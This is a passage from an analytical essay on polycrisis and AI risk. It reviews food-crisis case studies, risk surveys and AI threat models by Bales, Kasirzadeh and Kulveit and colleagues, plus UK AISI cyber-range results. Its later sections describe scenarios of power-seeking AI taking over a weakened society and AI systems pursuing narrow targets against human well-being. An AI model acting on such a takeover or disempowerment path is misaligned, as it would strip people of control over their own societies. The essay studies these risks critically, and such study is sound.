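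Ostrom was cautious about applying this to the whole planet, and in a 1999 Science article she and four colleagues listed the difficulties. There are more people to organise, they have less in common, and the resources they share affect one another. Change comes faster than people can learn from it. Countries, unlike the members of a village, can refuse to be bound by an agreement. And because there is only one Earth, people can't learn from the failure of another, as villages can when a neighbour ruins its pasture.

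AI development meets some of Elinor Ostrom's conditions for cooperation. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, which makes them more like the small fishery at Alanya than the large one at Izmir, and they know each other well. But they can't see into each other's data centres as easily as a fisher can see another boat in his spot, and new competitors can enter. Penalties that start small and grow with each offence also work only if the first offence is survivable.

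### What invented payoffs can show

None of the models is based on measurements of what AI developers stand to gain or lose, so none can establish that developers are in a trap. A model can, however, be a counterexample to a claim about what must happen. Schmachtenberger holds that repairing the present system is formally impossible because competition defeats restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms compete for profit with no law to restrain them, and for some payoffs they still hold back. Competition therefore doesn't logically guarantee ruin, although real companies may not resemble the firms in the model.

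The models also help identify where people who want to race disagree with people who don't. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), those who want to be first to build human-level AI describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper disputes their payoffs, arguing that they overestimate the prize, underestimate the danger, and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It asks readers to trust only the order of its own payoff numbers, not their size. The order is enough to tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, but working out how much trust is necessary, or how large a fine would have to be, also requires the sizes, which nobody knows.

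Company leaders' statements don't settle whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join, and he answered, "I think so." If he meant it, he is in a stag hunt. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say so, since he gains if his rivals believe him and hold back. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said he would prefer a joint slowdown, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, which is a reasonable worry in either game.

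Companies' actions when restraint would hurt them are better evidence of which game they are in than their leaders' statements, but actions can mislead too. Companies race in a prisoner's dilemma, and they also race in a stag hunt if they don't trust each other. The most revealing case would be a company deciding whether to hold back when it knows its rivals are doing so.

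## What past crises, expert surveys and risk assessments show

Researchers have looked to past crises and expert opinion for evidence of how often trouble in one part of the world spreads to another, which models with invented payoffs can't show. Most of this work concerns polycrisis. It bears less directly on metacrisis, by suggesting which conditions make many crises worse at once.

### How the food crises of 2008 and 2022 spread

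In August 2025, Ajay Gambhir and 27 co-authors, including Thomas Homer-Dixon of the Cascade Institute, published *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* in Nature Communications. They worked backwards from two occasions when food and energy prices rose sharply together.

Before 2008, oil became expensive because demand for energy was growing while older oil fields declined. This raised the cost of fertiliser and of running farm machinery. It also made biofuels more attractive, so farmers grew fuel crops on land that could have grown food. Then a long drought in Australia cut harvests, and some governments restricted food exports. These restrictions are a small example of coordination failure, because each one protects the country that imposes it but raises prices for everyone else. Political unrest followed in many places.

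In 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas and grain supplies at the same time, and the shortages made each other worse. In rich countries, energy can account for 40–50% of the variable costs of growing crops, including the energy used to make fertiliser and pesticides. Food prices had already been rising as economies recovered from the pandemic. Over 60 million more people were in a food crisis in 2022 than in 2021, although part of the increase came from counting more countries.

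The main link from energy to food is well established and shows up in what farmers pay for fertiliser. How much the other factors contributed is less clear. Gambhir and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute many of them, and their diagram of the 2008 crisis puts a question mark after speculation in grain futures. They also list the floods in Pakistan among the pressures on food prices in 2022. The floods caused hunger in Pakistan, but they can't have caused the surge in world food prices, because prices peaked in March and the floods began in June.

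The price of rice shows why the weights matter. It roughly tripled in the 2008 crisis, after India and Vietnam restricted exports. In the first half of 2022 it stayed fairly steady because harvests had been good and stocks were large, even though rice farmers also need fertiliser. The same energy shock therefore hit some crops much harder than others. Comparing these crops would help researchers identify which links in the chain caused the damage.

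Both crises came as a surprise. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the UN's food agency didn't foresee the 2008 price rises even a year earlier, and few people in late 2021 expected the invasion. The paper repeats an argument that governments improved their data after 2008 but didn't build lasting resilience, which could have kept the invasion from setting off a new food crisis. Emergency funding for food rose from $3.5 billion in the earlier crisis to $12 billion in 2022. But donors met only 61% of appeals, down from 92%, which implies that agencies' requests had grown about fivefold.

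Gambhir and colleagues also add economic power, which the model of slow stresses and sudden triggers lacked. In their diagram of 2022, it forms a layer beneath the stresses and includes the few companies that dominate oil, gas, seeds and fertiliser, as well as Europe's dependence on Russian fuel. This partly answers the critics who complained that polycrisis theory has no culprits. They note that the five biggest traders of farm commodities made huge profits in 2022. These traders gained from the crisis, but it would take more evidence to show that they helped cause it.

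### A method drawn from two crises

From these two cases, the authors derived a method for assessing risks that cross from one system to another. It has seven steps, which assessors may revisit or take in a different order:

1. Describe each system, including who runs it, who profits from it and who would suffer if it failed.
2. Map the connections through which trouble could pass, such as the effect of gas prices on fertiliser.
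3. Identify possible responses, from larger local grain stores to a complete change of energy source.
4. Look for trade-offs and weaknesses in those responses. New ports for liquefied gas can replace Russian supplies, for example, but they may also tie a country to gas for longer.
5. Write storylines of how the risks could spread, both with and without the responses.
6. Simulate the storylines with computer models where suitable ones exist.
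7. Put the responses into practice, monitor them and revise the assessment.

Seven working practices apply throughout. For example, assessors should involve the people at risk, draw on several disciplines, consider harm to other species, state their uncertainty, and have someone look for flaws in their assumptions.

The fourth step, which guards against relieving one crisis by worsening another, is probably the most valuable. The sixth is the hardest. Gambhir and colleagues reviewed existing food and energy models and found none that covered everything at work in the two crises. A model can fail because its starting data are slightly wrong (the butterfly effect) or because it omits a process that is negligible now but becomes dominant later (which they call the hawkmoth effect). AI could easily be such a process.

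It is less clear that the method works. Its developers identified its elements in two workshops where they discussed the crises of 2008 and 2022, then applied it to the same two crises and concluded that it could capture much of what had happened. That result was to be expected, because those crises had informed the method. They also compare nine frameworks on eleven requirements they chose themselves, and only theirs fully meets them all.

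Trials in new places are a better test. In one, in Ghana's Volta River basin, officials, farmers, fishers, retailers and others mapped the risks to their food supply in workshops. The maps linked droughts, floods and spills from dams to fertiliser in the water, debt, unstable food prices and dependence on imported machinery. Participants also found that existing help, such as subsidies for seeds and encouragement to plant drought-resistant crops, treated individual symptoms. Findings like these could help an official decide what to look into next. But the researchers lacked the data to measure how strongly the risks affected one another, and all the trials reported gaps in data. A full assessment could take months or years, so the authors suggest that people with less time use the method as a checklist.

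The paper discusses AI through a hypothetical example, in which the technology spreads through the energy industry while the climate warms. It lists questions that an assessor should ask, including whether AI would speed up the invention of clean technology, increase the demand for electricity or help companies find more oil, and who would control it. These are sensible questions, but the paper doesn't try to answer them.

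### What the Davos survey measures

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026, is the best-known source on how experts see the links between risks. The Forum surveyed people in its own network, including business leaders, academics and government officials, and used 1,302 of their responses. They answered between 12 August and 22 September 2025, so their answers do not reflect AI systems released later.

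To draw its map of connections, the Forum showed each respondent ten risks picked at random from a list of 33. For each risk, the respondent could choose up to five others that it was likely to trigger. The size of a risk on the map depends on how often respondents linked it to another risk, as either the trigger or the result. The map omits links that fewer than 25% of respondents chose.

Only 934 people answered this part, so at most about 280 considered any one risk. Someone who picked five consequences at random would choose any particular one about 16% of the time. If the 25% threshold refers to the people who considered the risk, as it presumably does, a link can appear on the map with only moderately more support than random choices would produce. The limit of five choices can also keep real links off the map when other consequences come to mind more easily.

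Inequality was the most connected risk for the second year running, and the World Economic Forum describes it as fuelling other risks. The count of connections can't support that description by itself, because it includes links in both directions, so a risk that respondents see mainly as an effect can score as high as one they see mainly as a cause. An economic downturn ranked second for connections but only 24th for severity over ten years. If respondents thought a downturn would cause so many other problems, they would probably have rated it as more severe. Perhaps they consider the links weak, or didn't think about them when they scored severity.

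A map of perceived links records what respondents believe and doesn't measure causes, even if every respondent is well informed. Suppose most experts say that recessions trigger unrest. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare countries in recession with similar countries that avoided one, and check that the unrest hadn't started first. The experts may have such studies in mind, or they may all remember the same dramatic case, and there is no way to tell which from their survey answers. Respondents also aren't asked how large an effect would be or how long it would take.

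It also gave respondents no way to say that one risk makes another less likely, so it can't help settle Drezner's objection that some crises relieve others.

AI's rank depends heavily on the question. When respondents chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, harmful outcomes of AI came eighth. When they rated the severity of all 33 risks, AI came 30th over two years and fifth over ten. Only 4% of respondents, around 50 people, chose AI for 2026. A small, worried minority can push a risk up the first list without much affecting its average severity score, which may explain why AI ranked so much lower over two years. The World Economic Forum suggests that people see the dangers of AI as still distant, or count them under other headings. For example, someone who fears AI-generated propaganda might give a high score to misinformation, which came second over two years.

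Opinions also follow the news. In the ranking of risks over the next two years, conflict through tariffs, sanctions and other economic weapons rose from ninth to first in one year, after a long series of trade disputes. That may be a reasonable response to events, but it makes the ranking a weak guide to surprises. The January 2020 edition ranked infectious diseases tenth by impact and left them out of its top ten by likelihood. One miss doesn't show that the experts were careless, since a pandemic is unlikely in any given year. To judge how well the rankings predict, researchers would have to compare many years of them with later events, and changes in the questions make this harder. In the 2025 edition, for instance, the World Economic Forum asked people to choose one current risk out of 33, while a year earlier they could choose up to five out of 20.

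### Fourteen traps

In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) asked whether humanity is getting stuck in evolutionary traps, an idea they borrowed from biology. Seabirds, for example, swallow floating plastic because they can't tell it from food, so a habit that once kept them alive now harms them. A human trap is a practice that helps people at first, harms their well-being worldwide or may do so later, and becomes harder to give up. This is broader than a multipolar trap, since competition is only one of the things that can keep people in a trap.

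The team worked at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a research institute, from 2020 to 2022. In a questionnaire, 28 of the centre's staff named a total of 61 processes that shape the modern world. After a series of seminars, ten of the authors proposed traps, which were narrowed to 14 in two workshops. Three authors then scored how far each trap had developed, using published data, the research literature and their own judgement.

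Their scale has four phases, which antibiotics illustrate. First, doctors start to use the drugs. Second, hospitals and farms worldwide adopt them. Third, resistant bacteria spread while few people notice. Fourth, medicine depends on drugs that are losing their power and can't easily manage without them. The researchers judged that 12 of the 14 traps might have reached this last phase, and that ten were growing.

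One of the two exceptions is technological autonomy, the danger that people come to rely on automated systems that don't serve human needs. The authors put it in the second or third phase and judged that it was growing, citing rising investment in AI and robots and new products such as self-driving cars. These trends are good evidence that AI is spreading, but they don't show that AI systems are drifting away from what people need. The authors acknowledged that many of AI's effects were still largely unknown.

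The same three authors judged how each trap affects each of the others, across 182 pairs. They found a net effect in 48% of the pairs, and in nearly all of these one trap made the other worse. They judged that one trap dampened the other in only about 3% of all pairs. The published counts are off by two, which doesn't change the pattern. Technological autonomy worsened eight of the other 13 traps, tying for the most with short-termism, overconsumption and global division (the fragility of cooperation between nations).

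Unlike the Forum's survey, this study allowed for dampening, and it found little. That is weaker evidence against Drezner than it looks, because harmful trends naturally tend to make one another worse, and a list of traps leaves out most of the things that dampen crises, such as new vaccines, spare grain or a mild winter. The study also can't show how strong the effects are, since it relies on the judgement of people who helped compile the list. They present it as a first step and invite scrutiny.

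Even on these generous terms, more than half of the pairs had no net effect. The results also support seeing coordination failure as a risk factor more than as the root of every problem. The authors judge that global division makes many other problems worse, but that short-termism and overconsumption do too.

### Fourteen stresses

*Global Systemic Stresses*, the Cascade Institute's 2025 report, covers 14 slow pressures that weaken the world's systems. In it, Lawrence and colleagues argue that many of the annual risk reports investors rely on mix sudden events with slow processes, confuse what could happen with what is already happening, and explain little about how one threat causes another. The Forum's list does mix events with processes, since it includes both the bursting of an asset bubble, which could happen in a week, and inequality, which builds up over decades.

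Their remedy is to track slow processes rather than sudden events. For each of the 14 stresses, including the spread of AI, they suggest indicators and data sources that would show whether it is getting worse. This improves on asking people how worried they are, because anyone can look up the figures later. However, they chose the stresses by surveying existing risk reports, so some of the opinions they set out to improve on may have shaped the list.

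A rising indicator also isn't enough to show that a stress is doing harm. The paper's test is whether recovery from shocks becomes slower or costlier. For AI, a researcher might check whether power grids take longer to recover from heatwaves in regions with many new data centres. Counting the data centres would show only whether the possible cause is growing.

The report also describes five conditions that can weaken any complex system. They include both concentration, because the failure of one hub can bring down a whole network, and the dispersion of power, because it lets small groups disrupt societies. Both can be dangerous, and AI might increase both at once. But unless someone can say how much concentration is safe, almost any change in who holds power could count as a stress.

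### What the reviews add

In a 2025 review, Mark and colleagues compare polycrisis with smaller disasters that researchers have studied closely. In Japan in March 2011, an earthquake set off a tsunami that flooded a nuclear plant's emergency generators, which led three reactors to melt down. In East Africa in 2020, the pandemic disrupted pesticide supplies during the worst locust invasion in decades, so more crops were lost when many families had already lost income. In 2017, the authorities sent emergency supplies from Puerto Rico to islands that Hurricane Irma had hit harder, which left Puerto Rico short of supplies when Hurricane Maria arrived two weeks later.

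These cases are more convincing than most claims about global systems because researchers could follow each step. They leave no serious doubt that disasters can interact and that the interaction can kill people. But the review also claims that in the present polycrisis, disasters of all these kinds will happen more often and keep setting one another off. A few well-documented cases can't establish how often something happens. Delannoy and colleagues counted national shocks and found no growth in their co-occurrence after 2000, which gives some reason to doubt the claim. Mark and colleagues also report a criticism that applies to much of this field, that people may be seeing connections between largely unrelated events.

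In *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk*, Liu and Renn (2025) try to combine research on polycrisis with older research on systemic risk, and to work out what both imply for risk assessment, governance and public communication. They argue that conventional risk management can't cope with risks that cross borders and sectors, and that policymakers should prefer responses they can change as conditions change. Preferring adaptable responses is good advice whenever the future is uncertain, whether or not crises are entangled.

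Liu and Renn find that most sources agree on five features of a polycrisis. Only the first, that several crises happen at once, must already have occurred. The other four, which include spread to other systems and growing damage, need only be possible or likely, so a polycrisis could exist by this standard before any crisis had spread. Liu and Renn call the definitions they collected almost identical in their key features, but one of them, which defines polycrisis as the sum of all stressors on the planet's health and names AI among them, doesn't require any interaction. Agreement on a definition also wouldn't show that a polycrisis is happening.

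### The shocks that did not spread

Gambhir and colleagues chose 2008 and 2022 because food and energy prices had surged together in both years. Studying cases chosen this way is a reasonable way to learn how a crisis can spread, but it can't show how often crises spread or which warning signs are reliable. Historians face the same difficulty. According to *Navigating polycrisis*, research on past environmental crises usually focuses on a few famous collapses, and its findings seldom generalise to other regions and periods.

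Suppose energy prices jumped 40 times in a century and food crises followed four of the jumps. A researcher who studied only those four might find that grain stocks had been low each time. If stocks were low in just ten of the 40 cases, low stocks would be an excellent warning sign, because a crisis followed them 40% of the time and never happened without them. If stocks were low in 38 of the 40 cases, they would be a poor warning sign, because a crisis followed only 11% of the time, barely above the 10% rate for all jumps. The four crises would look the same either way, so the researcher would also need to study the jumps that no crisis followed, which case studies of food crises leave out.

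A list of shocks that includes those that failed to spread would do more to settle the dispute about polycrisis than another diagram of the 2008 financial crisis. The researchers in Ghana could also help by predicting which problems will spread from farming to fishing in the next drought and which will stay within farming, then checking afterwards. Monitoring is already the last step of their method, so this would take little extra work.

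Past crises provide very little evidence about AI, which played no known part in the food crises of 2008 or 2022. The closest older parallel is probably automated share trading. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by about 9%, much of it within minutes. A five-second pause in trading on a Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses within the hour. Those programs were far simpler than today's AI systems, and the next failure might not stop so easily. But a fair study of how AI failures spread would have to include this crash, along with all the smaller failures that people have forgotten because they led to nothing worse.

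## Scenarios in which AI harms make each other worse

Where past crises offer little evidence about AI, some philosophers and AI researchers have written threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe. Of these, *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, draws most directly on the idea of a polycrisis. Bales asks whether several AI harms that humanity could survive separately might together destroy its long-term potential.

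### A world much like this one

Bales assumes three things about the coming decades without arguing for them:

1. Power remains divided among many people, companies and governments. Some will be much stronger than others, but nobody can safely defy everyone else at once.
2. AI speeds up social and technological change, and people sometimes fail to adapt. But they can still follow what is happening and respond, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions.
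3. AI agents become common, but none resembles the paperclip maximiser, Nick Bostrom's imaginary system that conquers the world to make ever more paperclips.

He also assumes that AI keeps improving quickly and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and scientific research.

These assumptions exclude the most familiar stories of AI takeover, at least at the start, so the argument may interest people who find those stories far-fetched. But the argument applies only under these assumptions, so it doesn't show how likely catastrophe is if AI becomes too fast for people to follow, or if one actor gains control early on.

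### How one harm could weaken the response to others

The model consists of three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the result will be or lead to an existential catastrophe.

Bales describes seven harms. People could misuse AI for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. AI could also cause accidents, reduce wages and employment, and concentrate wealth and power. Accidents would increase only if AI did more damage than whatever it replaced. It might make more mistakes than people but be cheap enough that companies use it anyway, or it might make fewer mistakes, but ones that each bring down a whole network.

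Most of these harms already exist, but on a small scale, far short of catastrophe. Bales's example of a costly cyberattack is WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, less than the service spends in a day. The argument that these harms could lead to catastrophe therefore depends heavily on the claim that they make each other worse.

Some harms might worsen each other directly, as when hackers steal the instructions for a weapon designed with AI. But Bales relies mainly on a more general mechanism, in which one harm reduces society's ability to respond to the rest. He thinks AI could reduce that ability in four ways.

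Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract. Drawing on Peter Turchin, and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Bales argues that inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may turn against the system, and others it has left behind may support them. A government busy with unrest or coup attempts will do its other work less well.

AI harms could also exhaust the institutions that deal with them. At the peaks of the Covid-19 pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity for anything else. Frequent disasters may leave communities too tired and defeatist to use the resources they still have.

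The rich might fail to act on AI harms because they don't suffer from them. An accident that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one. This argument is convincing for some harms but not others. For example, a private hospital offers limited protection against an engineered virus.

Fourth, disinformation could lead people to believe false claims or distrust true ones while AI is changing society so fast that even careful people struggle to stay informed. People might then be unable to agree on what the problem is, let alone what to do about it.

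In a hypothetical example, AI causes two harms that would each do 100 units of damage if nobody responded, and society normally blocks 80% of each. The remaining damage is 20 + 20 = 40 units. If the first harm weakens society so much that it blocks only 50% of the second, the remaining damage rises to 20 + 50 = 70 units, even though each harm would still do 100 units of damage if nobody responded.

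The mechanism adds the most damage where society now copes well. If society had blocked only 10% of the second harm to begin with, losing that ability completely would add 10 units of damage. The total also can't exceed 200 units, which is the damage the two harms would do if nobody responded. So a weaker response can't by itself turn moderate harms into an existential catastrophe.

Feedback between harms makes the harms themselves grow. Bales suggests that disinformation might make society work less well and so raise unemployment, which would leave people more alienated and more open to disinformation. If the first pass through this loop adds 30 units of damage and each later pass adds half as much as the one before, the total added approaches 60. If each later pass adds 90% as much, the total approaches 300. Bales mentions such loops only in a note, but his third claim may depend on them.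 Nobody has measured how quickly a real loop fades.

### Three routes to existential catastrophe

One scenario is extreme concentration of power. A few people, companies or countries might receive most of the benefits of AI, and rulers with automated armies and surveillance could keep control with little help from anyone else. Weakened institutions would struggle to stop them. Even if everyone survived, a world of permanent dictatorships would have lost its chance of a much better future.

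This route requires some very capable governments, but the argument about interaction implies that governments would become weaker. Bales answers that AI might weaken some states and strengthen others, or weaken a state enough to allow a coup, after which the new ruler builds a stronger one. Either is possible, but both make the path from crisis to dictatorship less direct. He also has to explain why the dictatorship would last. Past dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died or lost a war. AI might remove some of these weak points, since automated soldiers don't desert, but it would still be hard for any government to last permanently.

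Bales calls the second route systemic control loss. People gradually hand most important decisions to AI because groups that hold back lose to those that delegate, which is a multipolar trap. The AI systems then compete to advance their owners' narrow interests, or pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human well-being. Bales admits that the world already works somewhat like this. He thinks AI could make it worse because fewer people might benefit, human preferences would have less influence, mistakes could be larger, and nobody has seen such a system before.

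The third route is takeover by AI systems that seek power. Bales argues that a society in polycrisis would be easier to take over, though he offers no new reason to think that AI would want power. People would be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response. Power might also already be concentrated in a few places, where a single strike could capture it. He mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered much of South America more easily than North America for this reason. In such a society, an AI system would need less ability to succeed, and less desire for power to think the attempt worth the risk.

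An AI takeover seems to conflict with the assumption that no AI is insatiable. Bales replies that his assumptions only describe how the scenario begins and don't restrict its outcome.

He doesn't claim that any of this is likely. He compares his method to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. He concludes that each of the three claims is plausible enough, given the stakes, to deserve further study. People could reasonably call each claim plausible and still disagree widely about the probability that all three are true. Someone who gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together 12.5%, while someone who gives each a 10% chance should give them 0.1%. Neither figure accounts for the chance that the starting assumptions are wrong.

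### Worn down, then pushed over

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, had already proposed a related threat model in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system suddenly causes a disaster, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

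She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals break into homes through smart refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, disinformation hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

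Kasirzadeh adds a threshold. In Bales's model, damage can increase steadily as society's response weakens, whereas in Kasirzadeh's, life may go on with occasional recoveries while the underlying systems become fragile, so visible damage is a poor guide to the danger. This is close to the polycrisis theorists' account of slow stresses and sudden triggers. Her scenario ends in collapse, while Bales would count a lasting dictatorship, even an orderly one, as a catastrophe.

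Her story doesn't illustrate the threshold very well. Her theory says that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the story involves a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would badly damage even a healthy one. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, she replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere quickly, but the world recovered from it. To show that a collapse would be an existential catastrophe, she would also need to explain why the survivors couldn't rebuild.

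Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason for better monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share warnings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. These measures would be useful even if her threshold doesn't exist. But the monitors would need to know which changes matter, and she leaves open how to tell that a threshold is near.

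### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that requires no attack, accident or crisis. They argue that economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't work without people. For example, a government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to shoot.

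If AI does the work, these reasons disappear. Companies that insist on human control lose business to those that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. People might remain comfortable for a long time while losing influence. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one system might fail to protect people from another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate economic problem, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The danger would have moved from the economy to politics, which they call a shifted burden.

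Bales describes harms that leave society less able to respond. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government that may be more capable than ever, with less crime and better services, but has less reason to care what its citizens want. Preserving society's capacity to respond wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Making every AI system obey its owner wouldn't be enough either, because the owners' incentives would be driving the change.

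This account is also closer to metacrisis theory because it identifies a common source as well as links between systems. That source is the advantage anyone can gain by replacing people with machines. However, the account does not attribute every global risk to it.

Kulveit and colleagues' best real-world evidence is that countries that depend on income from oil or other resources tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can outlast some of the incentives that helped create them. Pensioners also have a lot of political influence in many democracies, although few of them still work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that no country has yet tried doing without the labor of both groups.

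### Thirteen categories and a legal definition

The literature review *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) began with 1,781 documents. After duplicates were removed, three people screened the remaining 1,452, and 86 were kept. The review sorts the risks into 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. It also lists 50 sources of risk, such as races between developers and the dominance of a few AI models that might all fail in the same way.

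The review supports Bales's first claim only by showing that researchers have proposed many kinds of harm. It didn't assess whether any of the risks was plausible, and many of the documents had not been peer reviewed. It suggests that risks could amplify one another but doesn't map which would affect which. Some of the categories also differ in kind, so counting them can't show how many separate dangers there are. "Economy" refers to where a harm occurs, "irreversible change" to how long it lasts, and "governance" to a failure to prevent other harms.

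The paper's definition of systemic risk comes from the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely along the value chain, for example from a model's developer to the businesses that build products on it.

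The Act's definition of systemic risk depends on the source and scale of a harm, while a polycrisis depends on crises in several systems affecting one another. If a leading model gave millions of people the same dangerous medical advice, that could be a systemic risk under the Act even if every hospital and government kept working normally. A drought that led to a war and a financial crash could be part of a polycrisis, but not a systemic risk in the Act's sense, because no AI model was involved. The two ideas overlap where an AI failure spreads, and the Act's preamble mentions chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

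Accumulative risk does not fit the legal definition well. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, much of the damage comes from large numbers of AI products, some of them ordinary. A regulator looking for risks specific to the most capable models could miss this damage.

### The interactions Bales leaves out

Bales sets aside interactions that reduce harm because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong, and he expects the harmful effects to dominate in such cases. He acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. AI might also make governments more capable, detect phishing emails, or help defenders more than attackers in cyberspace.

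That is reasonable for a study of possible failures, but it can't establish that interactions make things worse overall. In the numerical example, suppose the first harm shocks society into blocking 95% of the second instead of 80%. The remaining damage is 25, compared with 40 if the harms didn't interact and 70 if the first harm weakened the response. Similarly, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, many countries introduced stricter rules for testing medicines. Drezner raised the same difficulty for polycrisis theory in general.

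Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes risks worse, and that people in them hardly resist. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many workers threatened by AI today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so disempowerment may not happen everywhere at once.

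The criticism is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts to restrain AI and explain why they might fail. Resistance also has to succeed to make much difference. The writers won some protections, but the Luddites didn't stop the machines. Resistance can also do harm, since the unrest that forces a government to regulate AI may leave it less able to deal with a pandemic. But Jedlička is right that researchers should consider how people in a scenario could react before concluding that they are powerless.

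### What 2026 did to the assumptions

Bales finished his paper on 15 February 2025 and warned that his survey of harms was a snapshot. His description of language models' cyber capabilities as rudimentary is now badly out of date.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their cyber skills by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks they can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports an estimate that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. An earlier estimate was eight months. At the newer rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier one.

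Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend, and it had so few long tasks that it could barely measure the limit of the model's ability.

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder test, which used a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately built-in way to break in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

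Although the test had important limits, the abilities it showed were not rudimentary. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

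Bales had also described AI's biological capabilities as too rudimentary to add much to the risk of biological weapons. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. Someone with a workable plan may still be unable to make the virus, and most viruses wouldn't make good weapons, so this is weaker evidence of a catastrophic biological threat than the cyber results are of a serious cyber threat.

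These findings strengthen the claim that AI could cause several serious harms, but they are not evidence that the harms interact, because a simulated network has no voters, hospitals or overworked officials. Researchers could test for interaction by checking whether organisations that face more AI-assisted attacks become slower to deal with unrelated problems. The official's advice to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days might cause such delays, because staff who are fixing weaknesses can't do other work.

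The assumption of a manageable pace still holds, but by a smaller margin. Bales wanted to exclude changes that happen over weeks or even hours, too fast for people to respond usefully. British officials are still building tests and giving advice. However, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the simulated network took five months to build and secure, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. If capabilities double every 4.7 months, they will have roughly doubled by the time such a test is ready.

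The results are much weaker evidence about whether AI agents will be insatiable. The testers told the models to break in, and although the models worked out how to do it themselves, the tests don't show what they would do without that instruction.

### Does faster AI strengthen the model?

Faster AI progress would make some parts of Bales's model more plausible and others less so. Harms that arrive close together are more likely to exhaust the institutions that deal with them, and people would have less time to learn which information to trust. But inequality usually takes years or decades to break a social contract. If AI becomes capable of taking over within a few years, a takeover wouldn't depend on the social contract breaking first.

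Faster change could also make people more likely to resist. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to a frog in slowly heating water, and gradual disempowerment likewise depends partly on people adjusting to each small loss. If millions of people lost their jobs in the same year, they would notice, and politicians would have a strong reason to act, though they might act badly.

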